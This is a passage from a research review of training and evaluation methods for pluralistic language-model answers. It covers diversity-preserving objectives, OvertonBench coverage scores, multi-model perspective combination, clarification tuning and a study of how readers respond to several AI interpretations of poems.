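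A related method, DQO, measures the variety of a group of answers by the determinant of a table of their similarities. For two answers with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², so duplicates score 0 and unrelated answers score 1. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* reports more variety in meaning without a loss of quality on stories, summaries, reasoning and general requests. Because the similarities come from embeddings, two opposite verdicts with a similarity of 0.91 would score only 0.17, and the method would give little reward for their disagreement.

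*Inverse probability scaling* divides an answer's reward by how often its outcome currently appears. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* uses the frequencies in each group of sampled answers:

scaled reward = r(o) / max(f(o), ε)

Here o is the outcome, which could be a reading, f(o) is its share of the group, and ε is a minimum that prevents extreme values. In a group of 16 with twelve answers for A and four for B, all with a reward of 1, each A earns 1.33 and each B earns 4. In the idealized case without a KL penalty, training settles at

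p(o) = r(o) / Σ r

If the reward is the share of raters who prefer each verdict, a verdict that 55% of raters prefer again appears 55% of the time. However, this result depends on where zero is on the reward scale. Adding 10 to both rewards would make the split almost exactly even but would not change the standard optimum. Poor answers must also have rewards very close to zero. If three good readings each have a reward of 1 and a hundred bad ones each have a reward of 0.05, the model will give a bad reading 62% of the time.

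On reasoning problems with a known list of valid solutions, switching from standard reinforcement learning to this method raised the share of solutions the model found from 16% to 44% on causal graphs, from 32% to 90% on three-dimensional structures and from 10% to 61% on logical rules. The method needs fairly large groups, since with groups of four the model found only 18% of the causal graphs. It also can't reward a reading that is missing from the group.

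### Setting a target mix of views

The balance that these rewards produce depends on quality scores and sampling. *Stance-distribution matching*, from Dierking and colleagues, lets the developer choose the mix. It adds a second penalty to the usual objective:

average reward − λ KL(p, p₀) − μ KL(P, q)

Here P is the model's distribution over readings, q is the target distribution and μ is the strength of the new penalty. If P₁ is the distribution that the usual objective would produce, the best possible model has

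P(s) ∝ P₁(s)^(1 − a) × q(s)^a, with a = μ/(λ + μ)

Suppose ordinary training with λ at 0.1 would turn a 55% majority into 88%, and the developer wants an even split. If μ is also 0.1, a is 0.5, and the majority falls to about 73%. Reducing it to 55% would require μ to be nine times λ. The penalty also protects the minority when λ is very small. With μ fixed at 0.1, the majority in this example can never exceed 88%, whereas without the penalty it would approach 100% as λ shrinks.

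The penalty doesn't change the relative probabilities of answers *within* each reading. If ordinary training makes a clear argument for secrecy a thousand times as likely as a garbled one, the penalty keeps that ratio, while raising the entropy weight in Soft Preference Learning would shrink it. In theory, this is a strong advantage for anyone who wants more readings without more errors.

One language model identifies which prompts involve the chosen disagreement, and another places each answer on a scale between its two sides. The method then pools the answers to all relevant prompts and compares them with the target. Dierking and colleagues argue that this suits real use, where the overall balance of views matters more than variation in repeated answers to one request. But matching a pooled target doesn't guarantee more than one reading of any particular text. If a model always recommended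 telling the brother's wife and always recommended secrecy in some other dilemma, the pooled answers would look evenly balanced.

The researchers ran two very preliminary experiments with one 8-billion-parameter model on the everyday decisions from CDEval. In each, they rewarded one side of one cultural-value dimension and set a target mix for another. The model moved toward the rewarded side on the first dimension and closer to the target on the second. They have not yet tested whether the method preserves steerability, and they suggest combining it with recognition tuning.

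### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the developer must supply | Measured effect on quality | Closest test to interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivPO | A measure of rarity and a quality cutoff | Little loss up to ρ = 40%, a large one at 50% | Chat requests and stories |
| ReDiPO | The base model, filters and embeddings | Small losses on some tests | NoveltyBench, which includes subjective questions |
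| Spectrum Tuning | Many answers from each person or source | Similar to the base model, below the assistant | Opinions of individuals and populations |
| Fine-tuning on a population | Thousands of answers from that population | Mixed effects on knowledge, damage to stories and jokes in one small model | Opinion surveys |
| Soft Preference Learning | Preference data and two weights | Gradual loss as w rises | Judged disagreement between chat answers |
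| DARLING | A judge of which answers differ | Reward rose, but so did variety on tasks with one right answer | Chat requests |
| Inverse probability scaling | A way to sort outcomes, and rewards with a meaningful zero | No loss on reasoning problems or molecule design | None |
| Stance-distribution matching | A scale of views, a target mix and two judges | Reward still rose in two small experiments | Everyday decisions that involve cultural values |

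None of these studies tested ambiguous sentences or competing interpretations of a literary text. Spectrum Tuning has the best evidence on contested opinions, because models trained with it matched people's answers on data sources they had not been trained on. Stance-distribution matching fits the problem best in theory but has the least evidence.

A method that works on creative tasks may not work for interpretation, because it can increase surface variety while leaving deeper patterns unchanged. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examined how stories open and how their emotions rise and fall, and found that both became uniform even when training included techniques meant to preserve diversity. Interpretations of a poem could narrow in the same way if each answer used different images but reached the same conclusion.

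The choice of method also depends on when the reading became rare. If supervised fine-tuning has already made "keep the secret" very rare, developers have to add base-model or human answers that give this reading before a new preference objective can help. If the reading is still common before preference tuning, a higher entropy weight or a target mix may be enough to keep it.

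## Giving several readings in one answer

Most people ask a chatbot a question once and read one reply, so they see a range of readings only if a single answer includes it. The Overton aim is to give such an answer. Tuned models already do this to some extent. Lake and colleagues found that they often combine several of the base model's answers into one longer response. But a longer response helps little if the user can't tell the readings apart or judge between them.

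A useful answer keeps the readings separate, ties each one to words in the text or to a value, says how strong it is, and leaves out readings that the text excludes. Take the last line of Sonnet 73, "To love that well which thou must leave ere long." Asked what "that" means, a model might give this poor answer:

> The word "that" has many possible interpretations. Some readers may connect it with love, others with ageing, loss or the passing of time. It might also suggest a journey the listener is about to take. It means whatever you feel it means.

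The only definite reading here is the journey, which nothing in the poem supports. A better answer would be:

> "That" probably means the speaker. The poem describes the speaker's decline three times, and in the line before this one, seeing that decline makes the listener's love stronger. But "leave" is hard to explain on this reading, since the speaker is the one who is dying. "Leave" fits better if "that" is the listener's own youth. The poem mentions "the ashes of his youth", but the phrase describes a fire that stands for the speaker. "That" could also be life itself, because night "seals up all in rest". This reading fits least well, because the line before is about love for a person.

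The second answer states a preferred reading and gives the reader the evidence needed to dispute it. For a moral dilemma, values largely take the place of the quotations used here. An answer about the brother's heart medication would name the value behind each verdict and the facts that strengthen it, such as how soon stopping the drug becomes dangerous.

### Testing coverage with OvertonBench

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured coverage by asking people whether an answer represented their own view. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 15 questions about politics, such as gun control and tariffs, and 45 about values and daily life, such as "Is piracy theft?" Each participant got three questions at random. For each question,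 they wrote a short statement of their view, voted on at least ten statements by other participants, and rated how well answers from eight models represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).

Software groups people who agreed and disagreed with the same statements, and each group counts as a separate view. An answer covers a group's view if the group's average rating is at least 4. The score for a question is the share of groups that the answer covers, and a second score weights each group by its size. For example, participants fell into six groups on gun control. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, for a score of 0.33, but these two contained about two-thirds of the participants, so its weighted score was 0.66. The other seven models covered none of the groups.

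Over all 60 questions, the models' adjusted scores ranged from 0.35 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3, above the 0.17 that covering exactly one group every time would have scored. Their weighted scores averaged 0.48, and only DeepSeek V3 beat the 0.52 that covering only the largest group every time would have scored. All eight answers together covered only 69% of the groups' views.

A score of 0.4 can overstate how many serious positions an answer missed, because some of the groups were tiny. On a question about gay conversion therapy, the published figures imply that two of the 13 groups held 50 of the 61 participants and the other 11 had one person each. Three models covered groups containing 82% of the participants but scored only 0.15. The groups' views also overlapped, since people approved of 49% of the statements from outside their own group. The weighted score better reflects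 how many people an answer leaves out, though covering a good minority argument raises it only a little.

Human studies are slow, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the ratings. To predict a person's rating of one answer, the model received the statement they had written and their ratings of the other seven answers. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, hardly better than the 0.70 from simply averaging the person's other ratings.

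The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between the judge's scores and people's, but this figure covers only the 15 political questions and comes from replacing the human ratings of one model at a time. Ranking all eight models by the judge's own scores gives a correlation with the human ranking of only about 0.26. Much of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which people ranked seventh and the judge ranked first. Without that model, the correlation is about 0.68. The judge might help a developer notice a large drop in coverage, but it can't reliably choose between models with similar scores.

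Coverage can also fall when a prompt reveals the user's belief. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found this by comparing models' answers with the claims people make in real discussions. A test that uses only neutral questions would miss the effect.

### Combining models trained on different communities

Telling a model to reflect diverse values is the obvious way to get more coverage, but it doesn't work reliably. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) found that such prompts often produce a rigid template of "on one hand" and "on the other". Its own method gets the views from separate models:

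1. Developers fine-tune copies of a small model on text from different communities. The paper used six copies of Mistral 7B, trained on left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and social media.
2. Each community model writes a comment on the user's question.
3. The main model receives the question and all the comments, and combines them into one answer.

Developers can use this method with a closed model because they only add text to its prompt. If a community is missing, they can train one more small model for it without changing the others.

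The researchers measured coverage by using an entailment classifier to count how many values from a list relevant to each situation were reflected in the answer. The method improved coverage over the best alternative by 27.8% for Llama 2 13B and 50.3% for ChatGPT, the two main models. It worked better with tuned models than with untuned ones, probably because tuned models are better at summarizing. This suggests that a model can pass on views from other sources even if it would rarely produce them itself.

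The range of readings still depends on which communities the developers choose. Six models that differ mainly in politics would probably give similar readings of Sonnet 73. Models trained on different schools of criticism might vary more, but the paper's tests used social situations and opinion surveys, not literary texts. Each answer also requires seven models, and the one that writes the summary can drop or soften a comment.

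### Rewarding coverage during training

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained a single model to give several perspectives in one answer. They started with a collection of social situations and machine-written perspectives that people had reviewed. They removed redundant perspectives and made sure each situation had at least five. They then trained the model in two stages.

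In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning on 16,000 examples taught the model to write a list of perspectives followed by a prose summary. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a small similarity model compared each answer's listed perspectives with the reference list to score it. Each reference could match only one perspective, so an answer couldn't earn credit twice for the same idea.

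The reward has three parts. Coverage earns up to 1.5 points, in steps, with 1.2 for matching at least 60% of the references and the full 1.5 for at least 80%. Distinctness earns up to 0.3 if no perspectives in the answer repeat each other. Correct formatting earns up to 0.2, which the answer loses if it contains near-duplicate lines. Suppose the reference list for the brother's secret has five perspectives:

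| The answer lists | Coverage | Distinctness | Format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three that match | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| The same three and a near-copy of one | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.3 |
| The same three and an unsupported one | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Four that match | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The reward discourages repetition but does not penalize unsupported perspectives, so it gives a model no incentive to leave out a doubtful view that might match.

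The trained Qwen3-8B scored 47.2 out of 100 on an entailment measure of coverage, tested on new situations from the same collection. The untrained version scored 27.3 when the prompt asked for several perspectives, and both the much larger GPT-5.4 and *Modular Pluralism* scored 39.2. The comparison favours the trained model because the references were mostly values, rights and duties, while the prompt for the untrained models suggested historical, technical and economic viewpoints, among others.

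The advantage was smaller on OvertonBench, where the trained model scored 0.428 and the prompted one 0.337. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.441, so prompting a strong model well can still match training a small one. These scores are not comparable with the human ones, because a model did the judging and Fu and colleagues changed the question. The model judged whether an answer *contained* a clear perspective that matched the person's view, not whether the whole answer represented that person.

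### When to ask what the user meant

A list of readings wastes a user's time if they already know which one they meant and could say so in a word. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, give the example of a question about a "national championship", which could be in tennis or golf. They argue that the model should ask, because a guess may be wrong and there may be too many possible answers to list. They trained models to do this in four steps:

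1. The model answers questions that people have labelled as clear or ambiguous, and the researchers set aside the ones it handles badly.
2. The model rewrites each of these with more detail. If its average uncertainty about the words of the question drops sharply, the researchers treat the original as one that the model *perceives* as ambiguous.
3. Each of these questions gets a request for clarification, either a standard one or one that the model writes about the particular ambiguity.
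4. The model trains on these requests and on an equal number of questions it already handled correctly, so that it doesn't forget how to answer clear questions.

When trained on 3,088 examples chosen this way, Llama 2 7B recognised ambiguous questions better on all five test sets than a copy trained on all 10,036 labelled examples. It also scored higher on clear questions. On ambiguous trivia questions, it scored 75.7 out of 100, compared with 71.3 for the copy, on a measure that penalises both missed ambiguities and needless requests for clarification. It scored only about 42 on questions whose answers depend on place or time.

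Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses an ambiguity when the model has information about only one reading, such as the tennis championship. The models in these tests are old, but OpenAI's current Model Spec also includes asking for clarification.

The best choice depends on who can settle the question. In "Anna told Maria that she had won the prize," a user who wrote the sentence knows who won, so the model can ask. Asking a reader of Sonnet 73 which meaning of "that" they have in mind only repeats the question they need help with. The brother's case needs both approaches. The model should ask how dangerous it is for him to stop the drug, because the reply could change the advice. But it should set out the verdicts before asking which value matters most to the user, because the user may not have thought of them all. When there are only two short readings, the model can answer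 both and ask which one applies.

### How readers respond to several interpretations

Even a good set of readings may not please the reader. In *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?*, Zhi, Long and colleagues (2026) had 400 crowdworkers interpret three poems, including Langston Hughes's "Theme for English B". The experiment was preregistered, meaning the main analyses were fixed in advance. 141 participants worked alone, 115 saw one interpretation by GPT-4o, and 144 could see three. For each poem, participants picked out a word or phrase, a line and a feature of style, and explained what each contributed. Trained graders scored the explanations from 1 to 5.

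People working alone averaged 1.65 for interpretation quality. One AI interpretation raised this by 0.87 points, and three raised it by 0.59. One interpretation also increased readers' enjoyment, appreciation of the poem and confidence, mainly among people who had never taken a college humanities course. Three interpretations increased none of these, and they lowered average confidence from 5.8 to 5.3 out of 7 among readers who had taken such a course.

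Readers often ignored the extra interpretations. The page showed one of the three from the start and had buttons for the other two. Readers opened neither in 42.1% of cases, one in 12.3%, and both in 45.6%. Some readers described the AI as a rival, and one felt that after such thorough answers "there was not anything else for me to say". This gives some support to Hua and Raley's worry that a model can take over the reader's work of interpretation.

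The three interpretations in the experiment discussed different stylistic features of a poem and could all be right at once, so they weren't rivals, and the result doesn't show that readers dislike rival readings. Readers also saw full-length interpretations rather than a short comparison like the good answer on Sonnet 73.

We also don't know whether AI made the readers' own interpretations more alike. Zhi and colleagues measured how much each reader's wording overlapped with the AI's text, but not how much readers differed from each other. In about 15% of cases, the reader's text was identical to the AI's. Readers who copied the same AI text must have ended up with the same interpretation, but the other readers' interpretations may have stayed varied.

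The researchers suggest offering help only after readers have tried for themselves. A model could apply this to rival readings by asking for the reader's interpretation first and then presenting the best argument against it. The experiment didn't test either arrangement.

### False balance, blandness and length

A list can make a weak reading look as good as a strong one. A model that tries to cover everything might give the journey the same weight as the speaker in Sonnet 73, or give a disproved claim as much space as the evidence against it. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a system can appear more pluralistic just by adding views, including unsupported ones, so evaluators need to check validity as well as coverage. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) reports that models overestimate the number of viewpoints in a set of arguments, which suggests they are prone to this error.

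OvertonBench offers little protection, because it counts any view that a group of participants holds. One of its questions even asks for a conspiracy theory that is likely to be true, so an answer could raise its score by defending popular theories without evidence. A simple safeguard is to report a second number with coverage:

validity = defensible readings the answer presents ÷ all readings it presents

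The good answer on Sonnet 73 presents all three defensible readings and nothing else, so it scores 1 on both coverage and validity. Adding the journey reading would leave coverage at 1 but lower validity to 0.75. Someone also has to check how strong the answer says each reading is, since it could include only defensible readings and still present the weakest as the strongest. False balance is a strong objection to answers that list views without weighing them, but a much weaker one to answers that also weigh them.

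Answers can also be bland. When Fu and colleagues asked a trained model about playing video games when there is no work to do, it listed ten perspectives, with about a sentence on each. The list covered a range of values but didn't take the situation into account. The entries on happiness, the right to leisure and the duty of self-care were much the same, and several others were warnings about neglecting work, even though there was none to do.

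An answer can also sound neutral while covering few views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared seven models' coverage of views on the 15 political questions with an earlier study's ratings of the models' political slant. The models that people had rated more neutral tended to cover fewer views, with a correlation of −0.41. Seven models are too few to establish a trend, but a vague centrist answer may well seem fair because it contains so little. The remedy is to argue each reading as its defenders would and then say where it is weakest, as the good answer on the sonnet does with the word "leave".

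The remaining objection concerns length. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that OvertonBench's score always improves as an answer adds perspectives, even though long answers are harder to read and including one group's view may reduce another group's approval. This is true of the formula, but the human ratings can offset the gain. If people feel less represented when they see their opponents' case beside their own, their group's rating may fall below 4. Fu and colleagues changed the judge's question partly because the original often favours an answer that takes one side. The benchmark might therefore underrate a good answer that presents several views, as well as overrate a padded one.

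A short answer can still have good coverage. The summaries from Fu and colleagues' smaller models averaged 314 to 349 tokens, compared with 784 for *Modular Pluralism* and 897 for a prompted 20-billion-parameter model, GPT-OSS. These figures exclude the list of perspectives that the trained models write first, but a developer could hide that list from the user. For most questions, a model could explain the two or three strongest readings in a sentence or two each and offer to expand on the others. It should still name the others briefly so that users know to ask about them.
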